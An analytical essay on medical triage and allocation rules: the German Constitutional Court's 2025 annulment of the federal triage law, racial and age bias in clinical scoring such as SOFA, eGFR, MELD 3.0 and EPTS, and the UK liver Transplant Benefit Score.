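Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the section, according to the law firm Heuking's note *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). The Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, supported them. The court decided the case on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November.

The doctors complained that the law violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. The court rejected the first claim because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without pointing to specific treatment decisions. It upheld the second claim. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a digest for law students, quotes the court's view that occupational freedom includes a doctor's discretion over whether and how to treat a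 patient. Section 5c restricted that discretion. A valid law may do so, but the court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one.

The Basic Law leaves legislation to Germany's 16 states unless it gives the federation a power to act. The closest such power covered measures against communicable diseases. The court held that these measures must help to contain or prevent a disease, as vaccination and hygiene rules do. Section 5c did not prevent infections but governed how doctors dealt with a shortage that a pandemic had already caused, and it applied equally to patients without the disease.

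The court also rejected several other federal powers as a basis for the law. The federation's power over public welfare does not extend to health care in general. Its power over private law did not cover section 5c, which applied whether or not a patient had a contract with the hospital, as an unconscious patient might not. The court saw no reason why the states could not write suitable rules themselves, although the spread of pandemics across state borders is a practical reason for a national rule.

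Two of the eight judges dissented. The official notice, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void and incompatible with the constitutional article on occupational freedom. The court held that the legislature that passed the section had no power to do so, although the court's 2021 order had told "the legislator" to act as soon as possible. The court did not decide whether the section burdened doctors too heavily, whether short-term survival was the right criterion, or whether hospitals should be able to withdraw treatment for the sake of another patient.

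Heuking concludes that doctors may now use their own discretion, within their duty of care. They may still rank patients by short-term survival, but federal law no longer requires it. Prosecutors can't charge doctors merely for departing from section 5c, but doctors whose decisions fall below professional standards still risk prosecution.

### Waiting for the states

The Ärztekammer Bremen, a professional body for doctors, welcomed the ruling. Its board had opposed the ban on ex-post triage since November 2022, and two of the doctors who had sued worked in nearby Bremerhaven. In the chamber's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), its president, Christina Hillebrecht, said the court's remarks on freedom of treatment would protect doctors from overregulation in other areas too. She regretted that the court had not examined the triage rules themselves.

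Disability representatives feared that the protection they had won in 2021 would now depend on where a patient lived. *DBR* (2025), a press release from the German Disability Council, called the ruling a "fatal signal". In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree quickly on uniform rules. They pointed out that the duty from the 2021 order still applied and that doctors' occupational freedom was subject to the ban on disability discrimination.

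The states have moved slowly. On 24 November 2025 Berlin's government told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2025), the state parliament, that it would press for a coordinated rule soon. The Green politician Wahlen (2025) then asked, in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, what the states had agreed so far and when a bill would follow. On 16 December the government answered that all 16 states should have the same rules, but that the states and their health ministers were still discussing whether and how to proceed together. It did not describe the contents of any agreement or give a timetable.

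In April 2026 the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) was still calling on the states to legislate. In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the Council asks them to keep the ban on ex-post triage and to prohibit judgements based on age, quality of life or a frailty scale. It also wants hospitals to appoint trained representatives to speak up for disabled patients during triage. Unless a state has legislated since then, no German statute specifies which patients doctors should treat first in a pandemic.

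The Library of Congress notes that, as an alternative to uniform state laws, the federal parliament could regulate contracts between doctors and patients through Germany's general equal treatment law, though parliament deliberately avoided that approach in 2022. The Disability Council also mentions amending the Basic Law. A federal rule based on contracts would have to deal with unconscious patients, who were one reason section 5c did not count as private law.

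### Can short-term survival itself disadvantage disabled people?

Any new law will face an objection that Hellman and Nicholson raise against saving the most lives, which neither court order answered. Some disabilities, such as a muscle disease that weakens breathing, lower the chance of surviving pneumonia, so people who have them will tend to lose out on treatment even if every forecast is accurate.

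The court held in 2021 that the Basic Law prohibits indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts disabled people at a disadvantage. Huster complains that it nevertheless approved short-term survival as a criterion without asking whether it has this effect. The court's reason was that the criterion involves no judgement about the worth of a life, but this does not address whether it puts disabled people at a disadvantage.

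The omission is more noticeable given the court's main argument against using long-term survival, which was that people with shorter life expectancies would regularly lose out. People with a lower chance of surviving the acute illness also lose out under the rule the court accepted, and it acknowledged that disabled people face a higher risk of dying from COVID-19. The court can still distinguish the two criteria by their aims, since short-term survival is about saving the patient and long-term survival is about how long the patient lives afterwards. This difference explains why short-term survival is less objectionable, but it doesn't show that the criterion is fair.

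An alternative is a lottery among everyone who could benefit. Suppose 20 patients will die without a ventilator and only ten ventilators are available. Ten of the patients have an 80% chance of survival with treatment. The other ten, most of whom have a muscle disease, have a 50% chance. Ranking by survival gives all ten ventilators to the first group, and an average of eight people live. A lottery gives about five ventilators to each group, and an average of 6.5 people live. Compared with ranking, the lottery raises each person's chance of survival in the second group from zero to 25% and lowers it in the first group from 80% to 40%.

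The Disability Council's proposal would lead to something like this. It accepts short-term survival as the sole criterion but uses it only to decide who qualifies for intensive care. Doctors may not compare the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving. This resembles Bagenstos's view that a hospital may not rank a disabled patient lower if treatment can help her. The Council does not say how doctors should then choose, which leaves a lottery or the order of arrival. It would also have to say how small a chance still counts as a real prospect, because a patient with a 5% chance could otherwise get a ventilator instead of one with a 90% chance.

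Supporters of ranking could cite another part of the 2021 order, which requires lawmakers to protect other patients' lives as well. In the example, a lottery saves 1.5 fewer lives than ranking for every ten ventilators, and some of the people who die as a result may also be disabled. That is a serious reason to accept the disadvantage, and probably a better one than the court's, but it weakens as the patients' chances of survival get closer. If those chances were 80% and 78%, a lottery would save only 0.1 fewer lives for every ten ventilators, yet strict ranking would still deny everyone in the second group any chance of a ventilator. Section 5c partly avoided this problem by excluding illnesses that made only a small difference, but it still let doctors rank patients by small differences caused by the acute illness.

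## Is it enough to leave personal characteristics out of the formula?

Many American protocols use the SOFA score to estimate short-term survival when ranking patients. SOFA has no entry for age, sex, race or disability. A stable disability can still worsen a patient's score, and two large studies from 2021 found that SOFA also overestimated Black patients' risk of dying.

### SOFA and race

*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of whom were Black. The SOFA score predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation of a popular triage protocol, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. These patients made up about four in five of the Black patients in the lower groups,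 according to *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*, a Penn LDI article by one of the researchers.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found an error in the same direction in records from 2014 and 2015, which covered 111,885 stays by 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 hospitals. Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, but Black patients were more likely to survive at a given score. Under the Pittsburgh policy's cut-offs, 2.7% of Black patients in the top priority group died, compared with 3.8% of white patients.

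To equalise the risk of death, the researchers had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points. By that measure, in a shortage so severe that only the top group got treatment, the protocol would have ranked Black patients too low in up to 2,601 stays, or 15.6%. In a mild shortage, where only the bottom group went without, the figure fell to 379, still more than half of the 669 stays in which the protocol would have denied a Black patient treatment.

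The evidence for the direction of the error is stronger than the evidence for its size. The figure of 2,601 probably overstates the number of individual mistakes, because the method equalised the average risk in the top group rather than the risk of patients near the cut-off. In the second group, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died. A Black patient who moved up from that group could therefore be much sicker than most people in the top group, and only slightly more likely to survive than the white patients who stayed in the second.

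Creatinine, which SOFA uses to measure kidney function, may explain part of the error. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with equivalent kidney function, so SOFA can give them extra points. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from the score, the racial difference in calibration shrank. But creatinine probably doesn't explain all of it. The Black patients in Miller and colleagues' study were also almost eight years younger on average, though a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

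Unlike those two studies, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* looked specifically at COVID-19. It found that Black patients in one large health system had higher SOFA scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* examined 498 intensive care patients whom a hospital system had scored during a COVID-19 surge in case it had to ration care. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. That protocol also aimed to save life-years, so SOFA may not explain the whole gap.

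### Spending as a proxy for illness

A blind score can also treat groups unequally because its makers trained it to predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The program's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses and past costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

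The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Using spending as a proxy therefore carried race into the score, and forecasting spending more accurately would not have helped.

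In the simulation that produced the study's best-known figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the enrolment cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more practical experiment, in which the researchers trained new models to predict different outcomes, again without race, had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

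The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million people. It then worked with the researchers on a version that still left out race but predicted a mixture of health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. A swap test, which researchers often use on language models, would not have detected the problem, because changing a patient's recorded race could not change a score that didn't use race.

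Hospital deaths are a better target for a triage score than spending, but they also depend partly on how staff treated each patient. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only patients who had no limits on their care, and the racial difference persisted.

### The race term in the kidney formula

In kidney care, the harm came from including race. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which they calculate from creatinine, age and sex. Older formulas also raised the result for Black patients. According to Bloomberg Law's *Racial Discrimination in Organ Transplants Alleged in Lawsuit* (2023), a Black patient who sued over the practice said it inflated scores by 16% to 18% and was based on a mistaken belief about Black people's muscle mass.

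American patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black woman's eGFR is 18 without the race term. Adding 16% brings it to about 20.9, so she can't start accumulating time until her kidneys get worse, while a white woman with the same blood test result starts at once.

The kidney formula and SOFA both rely on creatinine, but they harmed Black patients in opposite ways. SOFA didn't adjust for race and made Black patients look sicker than they were, which lowers their priority for a ventilator. The kidney formula did adjust for race, but it made them look healthier than they were, so they joined the transplant queue later. Whether adding a characteristic helps a group therefore depends on how accurate the adjustment is and whether the hospital gives sicker patients higher or lower priority.

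The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned formulas with a race term for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that people had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that a correction took effect on 5 January 2023. Transplant programmes had to check their lists for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, a candidate qualifies if their eGFR was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. OPTN then backdates the waiting time to the day of that result.

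The correction itself uses race as its first eligibility criterion, so programmes do not assess white candidates for it (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). It restores time that a Black patient would have had under a race-neutral formula, so it doesn't make her life count for more. A fully blind rule could not have identified the people who had lost that time.

HCPLive (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The study behind these figures found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates, but donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves others down.

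The correction has also missed people. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible, but only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed to prove their case. Patients who had less medical care in the past may well be less likely to have such records, and if so, the correction is less likely to help some of the people who need it most.

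### Why a score can't be fair in every way

The usual remedy for errors like SOFA's is to check calibration in each group. But a score can be well calibrated in every group and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose a score assigns each patient either a 60% or a 20% risk of dying on a ventilator, and these figures are correct in two groups of 100 patients. Group A has more high-risk patients, so 40 of its members would die, compared with 30 in group B.

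| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated high risk (60%) | 50 | 25 |
| Deaths among them | 30 | 15 |
| Patients rated low risk (20%) | 50 | 75 |
| Deaths among them | 10 | 15 |
| Survivors wrongly rated high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Deaths wrongly rated low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

If the hospital refuses ventilators to high-risk patients, a third of the people in group A who could have survived will go without one, compared with a seventh in group B, even though a high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups.

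The arithmetic behind this is general. Let *p* be the share of a group who would die, *v* the share of its high-risk patients who would die, and *s* the share of its deaths that the score rates as high risk. The share of survivors wrongly rated high risk is then:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

For group A, this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have different death rates, but a high-risk rating means the same thing in both (equal *v*) and the score catches the same share of deaths in each (equal *s*), then the share of survivors wrongly rated high-risk must differ. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a score whose high-risk ratings are always right. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for the wider point that many fairness criteria are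 incompatible.

The hospital could move 25 of group A's high-risk patients into the low-risk category. If it chose them at random, the share of group A's survivors wrongly rated high-risk would fall to about 17%, close to group B's 14%. But a third of the "low-risk" patients in group A would then die, compared with a fifth in group B. Patients with the same real chance of survival would also get different priority because of their group, which a no-weighting rule forbids.

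For triage, calibration seems the better requirement, because a hospital can't save the most lives with estimates that mean different things for different people. But calibration doesn't answer Hellman and Nicholson's objection. Group A still bears more of the harm from the score's mistakes because more of its members are at high risk. A more accurate score could reduce that harm, and so could setting aside some ventilators for a lottery.

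*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Doctors had admitted 43.4% of white patients and 28.6% of Black patients. A model without race was well calibrated, but among the patients doctors admitted, it identified 65% of white patients and only 54% of Black patients. Adding race lowered the share for Black patients to 43% and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. The model also predicted doctors' decisions rather than patients' needs, so if doctors had admitted too few Black patients, adding race would have helped the model repeat the mistake.

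Using race can also improve a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* describes a single model that underestimated Black patients' risk. Separate models for Black and white patients largely removed this error, but they detected a different share of true cases in each group.

### What recent audits found

Developers often don't check for these problems. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on risk models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

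A score can have a good AUC and still have these problems. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021), the widely used APACHE IVa score had an AUC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients. But *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the same score consistently predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

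SOFA-2, an updated version of SOFA, appeared in October 2025. Its developers tested it on more than 3 million admissions but did not check its performance by age, sex or race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did so for 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital and found similar calibration across the recorded racial groups. However, the hospital had no recorded race for 14.3% of patients, and those patients died at nearly twice the overall rate. If many of them belonged to one group, the results by race could look different.

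Leaving out age was the larger problem because it makes predictions less accurate. SOFA-2 predicted too many deaths among younger adults and too few among people aged 75 and over. At a score of 10, 19.3% of patients aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of the oldest group. A protocol using this score would treat a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with 10 points equally, although the younger patient would probably be more likely to survive. Among 2,648 COVID-19 patients, age alone predicted death better than the original SOFA score did, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024).

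Removing a characteristic may also change outcomes less than its supporters hope. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. In 2022 its developers replaced race with two clinical facts, the length of the fever and any earlier infection. The new version detected infections at more similar rates in Black children and other children. It changed the advice for 34 of 112 Black children, usually in favour of a catheter, but patients' expected outcomes did not change significantly.

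This is weak evidence that the revision made no difference. The sample was small, and the estimated gap in outcomes between the groups fell by about half, though chance could explain the drop. The researchers also valued outcomes by what insurers or patients might pay, so their measure of benefit was partly a measure of spending.

### Points for deprivation and race

Some proposals go beyond correcting errors and deliberately favour disadvantaged people. Miller and colleagues point out that a score that is fair between individuals in intensive care can still be unfair between communities, because Black communities are likely to need intensive care more often. One proposal reserves some treatment for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients only against others in the same category. Another adds an index of disadvantage to the ranking, as the 2021 Pittsburgh policy did for the poorest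 neighbourhoods.

The argument for giving extra points to patients from poor districts is that poverty and poor medical care can leave people with more organ damage before the emergency begins. A triage score gives them lower priority because of that damage, and the points compensate for it. The argument against is that an address is a crude proxy for hardship, so the points go to wealthy people in poor districts and miss poor people in rich ones. The hospital also expects to save slightly fewer lives if the points put a patient with a 65% chance of survival ahead of one with a 70% chance.

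Using deprivation only to break ties largely avoids that drawback. American vaccine guidelines used the Social Vulnerability Index this way. The index ranks small areas by 15 factors, including unemployment, disability and the size of the minority population, so using it brings race and disability back into the decision indirectly. Even as a tie-breaker, it means favouring one of two patients with equal chances because of where that patient lives.

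New York and Minnesota counted race directly when COVID-19 drugs were scarce. In December 2021 New York's health department told doctors to treat being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor for severe illness, citing longstanding inequalities. Minnesota's scoring system for antibody treatments gave extra points to patients who were not white.

These rules differ from points for a ventilator because a drug that prevents severe illness can do more good for people at higher risk. A drug that halves the risk of death saves two lives per 100 people treated if their risk is 4%, but only one if it is 2%. Supporters could therefore defend the use of race as evidence about who would benefit, as well as compensation for past injustice.

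That defence works only if race still predicts risk after doctors have considered age, vaccination and other illnesses. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* cites a New York study in which higher rates of infection and hospitalisation explained the higher death rate in Black communities. A higher infection rate doesn't justify favouring one infected patient over another, though a higher hospitalisation rate could, but only if the patient's known illnesses don't already account for it. Critics also objected that two patients with identical medical records could get different priority because of race alone. The kidney correction is easier to defend on this point, because each candidate needs a test result showing that the old formula had delayed them.

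The courts never decided whether New York's guidance was lawful. Two white residents of New York City sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in March 2022 because they had not shown that the guidance had harmed them or was about to. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Justice Samuel Alito accepted that the shortage had passed, but wrote that the court should be ready to review any new attempt to ration treatment by race. Minnesota had already removed race from its scoring in January 2022, after a conservative legal group threatened to sue.

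## How do organ allocation formulas use age, sex and habits?

Donated organs are scarce, so transplant networks use formulas to rank patients, and some of these formulas explicitly include age or sex. Habits and disabilities matter mostly earlier, when a hospital decides whether a patient may join the waiting list.

### Extra points for women who need a liver

In the United States, livers go mainly to the sickest suitable patients. Since 2002 the waiting list has ranked patients by their score on the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which uses blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months without a transplant. Patients with higher scores get offers earlier.

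The original MELD score did not include sex, but women did worse under it. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards, and women had 30% higher odds of death. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* attributes most of the disparity to creatinine. Women have less muscle than men on average, so they produce less creatinine and got fewer MELD points for equally poor kidney function. Creatinine therefore acted as a proxy for sex in MELD, much as it seems to have acted as a proxy for race in SOFA.

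A revised score, MELD 3.0, became the American standard in 2023. It gives women an extra 1.33 points, limits how much a high creatinine can add, and includes albumin, a protein that the liver makes. When albumin is normal, the formula multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 11.14, so the extra points have the same effect as a 13% rise in creatinine. A woman with a creatinine of 1.6 then gets the same total as an otherwise identical man with 1.8.

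MELD 3.0 uses sex as evidence about short-term survival. The points for women only bring their scores closer to their real risk of dying, and don't count their lives for more. A swap test would still flag the formula, since changing a patient's recorded sex changes the score. The race term in the kidney formula was also an adjustment to creatinine, but it made Black patients wait longer, so such adjustments need good evidence.

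There is good evidence that the sex term improves prediction, but weaker evidence that it improves survival. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that MELD 3.0 raised the c-statistic, which is interpreted much like an AUC, only from 0.862 to 0.869. However, the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women, compared with 4% of men. Early studies suggested that it would prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list. But by 2026 *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* had concluded that MELD 3.0 failed to improve survival for women on the list. One possible reason is that many of the livers small women would be offered are too large for them.

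*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation systems, mentions women's greater distress and poorer quality of life after a liver transplant as another justification for the points. This may justify better care afterwards, but it has no bearing on who will die while waiting, so points awarded for that reason would be a direct weight on sex.

### Age in the American kidney score

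Kidney patients can often survive for years on dialysis, so American kidney allocation depends less on urgency and more on waiting time. For the best kidneys, however, it also uses a forecast of how long the patient will live. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the formula, which has four inputs: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. For someone on dialysis who has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, it reduces to:

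raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

Patients under 25 count as 25. Diabetes adds 1.262 and slightly reduces the effect of age and dialysis.

A 30-year-old who has spent two years on dialysis, with no diabetes and no earlier transplant, scores 0.235 for age and 0.346 for dialysis, or 0.58 in total. A 60-year-old with the same history scores 1.645 and 0.346, or 1.99. OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts these raw scores into percentages by comparing them with the scores of everyone on the adult waiting list. A low percentage means a long expected survival, and patients at 20% or less get priority for the best kidneys.

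| Patient after two years on dialysis | Raw score | EPTS | Priority for the best kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 0.58 | 4% | Yes |
| Aged 48 | 1.43 | 18% | Yes |
| Aged 60 | 1.99 | 38% | No |
| Aged 30, with diabetes | 1.66 | 24% | No |

The best kidneys are the 20% expected to last longest, based on the donor's characteristics. If one becomes available near both patients' hospitals, the 30-year-old will normally rank ahead of the 60-year-old, even if the older patient has waited several years longer. EPTS is not used for the other 80%. Those are allocated by waiting time, tissue matching and similar factors, so these two patients would rank about equally if they had waited equally long and matched the donor equally well.

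OPTN gives two reasons for the priority. The first is that a long-lasting kidney is partly wasted in someone who will die long before it fails. The second is that a short-lasting kidney in a young patient will fail early, which sends the patient back to the waiting list. The first reason concerns only life-years, but the second also matters to people who care about the number of patients saved, because each repeat transplant uses a kidney that someone else could have had.

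EPTS is a life-years formula that uses age to forecast survival after the transplant. It values a year of the 60-year-old's life no less than a year of the 30-year-old's. People who reject life-years will still object to it, and disability advocates might too, because it lowers a patient's priority for having a chronic illness. In the last row of the table, a 30-year-old with diabetes ranks below a healthy 48-year-old. Type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood and isn't caused by a patient's habits, but the formula doesn't distinguish it from type 2.

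The forecast is also only moderately accurate. Its c-statistic is 0.69, and adding every other available factor would raise it only to about 0.72. OPTN acknowledges that EPTS distinguishes very different patients better than similar ones, and says this is why it sorts patients into two groups. But a cut-off still divides similar patients. After two years on dialysis, a 49-year-old scores 19% and keeps the priority, while a 51-year-old scores 22% and doesn't.

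Patients can also lose the priority by waiting. After two more years without a transplant, the 48-year-old in the table would be 50, with four years on dialysis and an EPTS of 25%.

### Priority for children

Patients who joined the American kidney list before they turned 18 rank ahead of adults, whatever their EPTS score, and they keep this priority after turning 18. Kidney failure can stunt a child's growth and disrupt schooling, so a long wait harms a child more than it harms most adults. That explains priority for a nine-year-old better than for a 25-year-old who joined at 17. Another 25-year-old who joined at 19 might have the same prognosis but would still rank lower.

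In such cases the rule comes close to weighting youth directly. Its best defence is practical, because if the priority ended at 18, a teenager could lose it just because no suitable kidney had arrived in time, and a 17-year-old might feel forced to accept a poor one.

Until recently, Britain ranked children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children waited five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, announced much higher priority for children when an adult heart is suitable for them, starting the following week. Doctors and families had campaigned for the change. The new rule uses age directly, but it can also be defended as a way to even out the chances of a transplant. Few donors are children,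 and small children can seldom use an adult's heart, although adults can seldom use a small child's heart either.

Liver allocation relies partly on size where allocation of other organs relies on age. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Paediatric Offering Data*, when an adult donor's liver is suitable for splitting, the smaller part can go to a hospital with a child or a small adult waiting. Surgeons can often give the larger part to another adult, so the child's transplant need not deprive anyone else of one.

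### Britain's five-year limit

British hospitals used to receive livers according to geographic zones and then choose the patient in greatest need. In March 2018 a national scheme replaced this for most livers from donors who had died in hospital after brain death. The scheme offers these livers to named adults, mostly according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated survival over five years with a transplant, minus the estimated survival on the waiting list:

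benefit = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the two halves of the formula came from separate statistical models, one of patients on the waiting list and one of patients after transplant. The inputs include the patient's age and blood test results, and features of the donor.

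The five-year limit can change which patient gets the liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two and a half years without a transplant and 30 years with one, and a 62-year-old would live eight months without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient would gain 27.5 years and the older patient about 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older patient about 4.3, so the older patient gets the liver.

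Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two co-authors reported in a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that the score ranked younger patients and some cancer patients low. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were (quoted by the technology blog AI Snake Oil in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*).

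Later modelling with data from 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit suggests that this was an exaggeration, but not a wild one. Many younger patients needed very severe liver disease before an offer became likely, while some older patients could reach that point before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant at all. The predictions show where the difference came from:

| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
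|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival. Younger and older patients both come close to that maximum with a transplant, so the score excludes the decades that a young patient might gain. It then depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. The two groups had equally severe liver disease on the usual scales, but the model predicted that the older patients would die much sooner without one.

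If that prediction is right, the older patients are in more urgent need, and the case against the score depends on the years it doesn't count. But the prediction may be partly wrong, because it relies on waiting-list records, and nobody can observe how long patients who left the list early for a transplant would have lived without one.

Counting survival over a longer period would help younger patients, though perhaps less than they hope. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* used a longer horizon and found that a transplant added 4.9 years of life for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. Older patients largely lose their advantage, but the youngest adults still don't rank first. This method also stops counting at a fixed point, so it leaves out some of the years the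 youngest adults gain.

The low ranking of cancer patients has a different explanation. Someone with liver cancer may still have fairly good liver function, so blood tests suggest they would survive a long time without a transplant. But the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer help. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which also looked at five years, found that patients whose cancer was within the usual transplant limits gained an average of 1.2 years of life, against 2.3 for patients without cancer. Among patients with a fairly low MELD score of 14 to 17, however, those with cancer gained 1.6 years and those without gained 1.1. Giving cancer patients lower priority on average is therefore consistent with maximising benefit over five years, but giving them lower priority than other patients with equally mild liver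 failure is harder to justify.

### The health service's reply

Defenders of the score answered that it had reduced deaths on the waiting list. They also argued that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant, because the cancer can return. Older patients had been more likely to die while waiting, but death rates became similar across ages under the new scheme.

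The scheme's longer-term results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Afterwards, the share ranged from 6% to 12% depending on the year, but the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that period.

Before the letter in The Lancet, the scheme's monitoring committee was already concerned about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and the health service's liver advisers had agreed in November 2019 to review their access. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

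In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups explained that the limit was set when there were too few long-term data, and asked for more emphasis on later years. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often appears in a person's thirties or forties. The groups also wanted the score to count quality of life on the waiting list. One patient described constant itching that made sleep almost impossible, and another had planned suicide.

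This use of quality of life would raise a patient's priority because her life is bad without treatment. It differs from the use that disability groups oppose in QALYs, which lowers a patient's priority because her life might still be imperfect after treatment. The British scheme already makes some room for patients like her. It randomly picks about a tenth of the livers it offers to named adults and reserves them for people with unusual conditions, which resembles the reserved supply that Hellman and Nicholson recommend.

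In 2025, an official review proposed replacing the scheme's design. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the draft, the review recommended that a new score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a needs-based calculation that includes quality of life, a calculator showing how a score arises, and an appeals process. The charity complained that some changes advisers had agreed on had still not been made after more than five years. It asked that hospitals remain free to choose recipients for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors had used this freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

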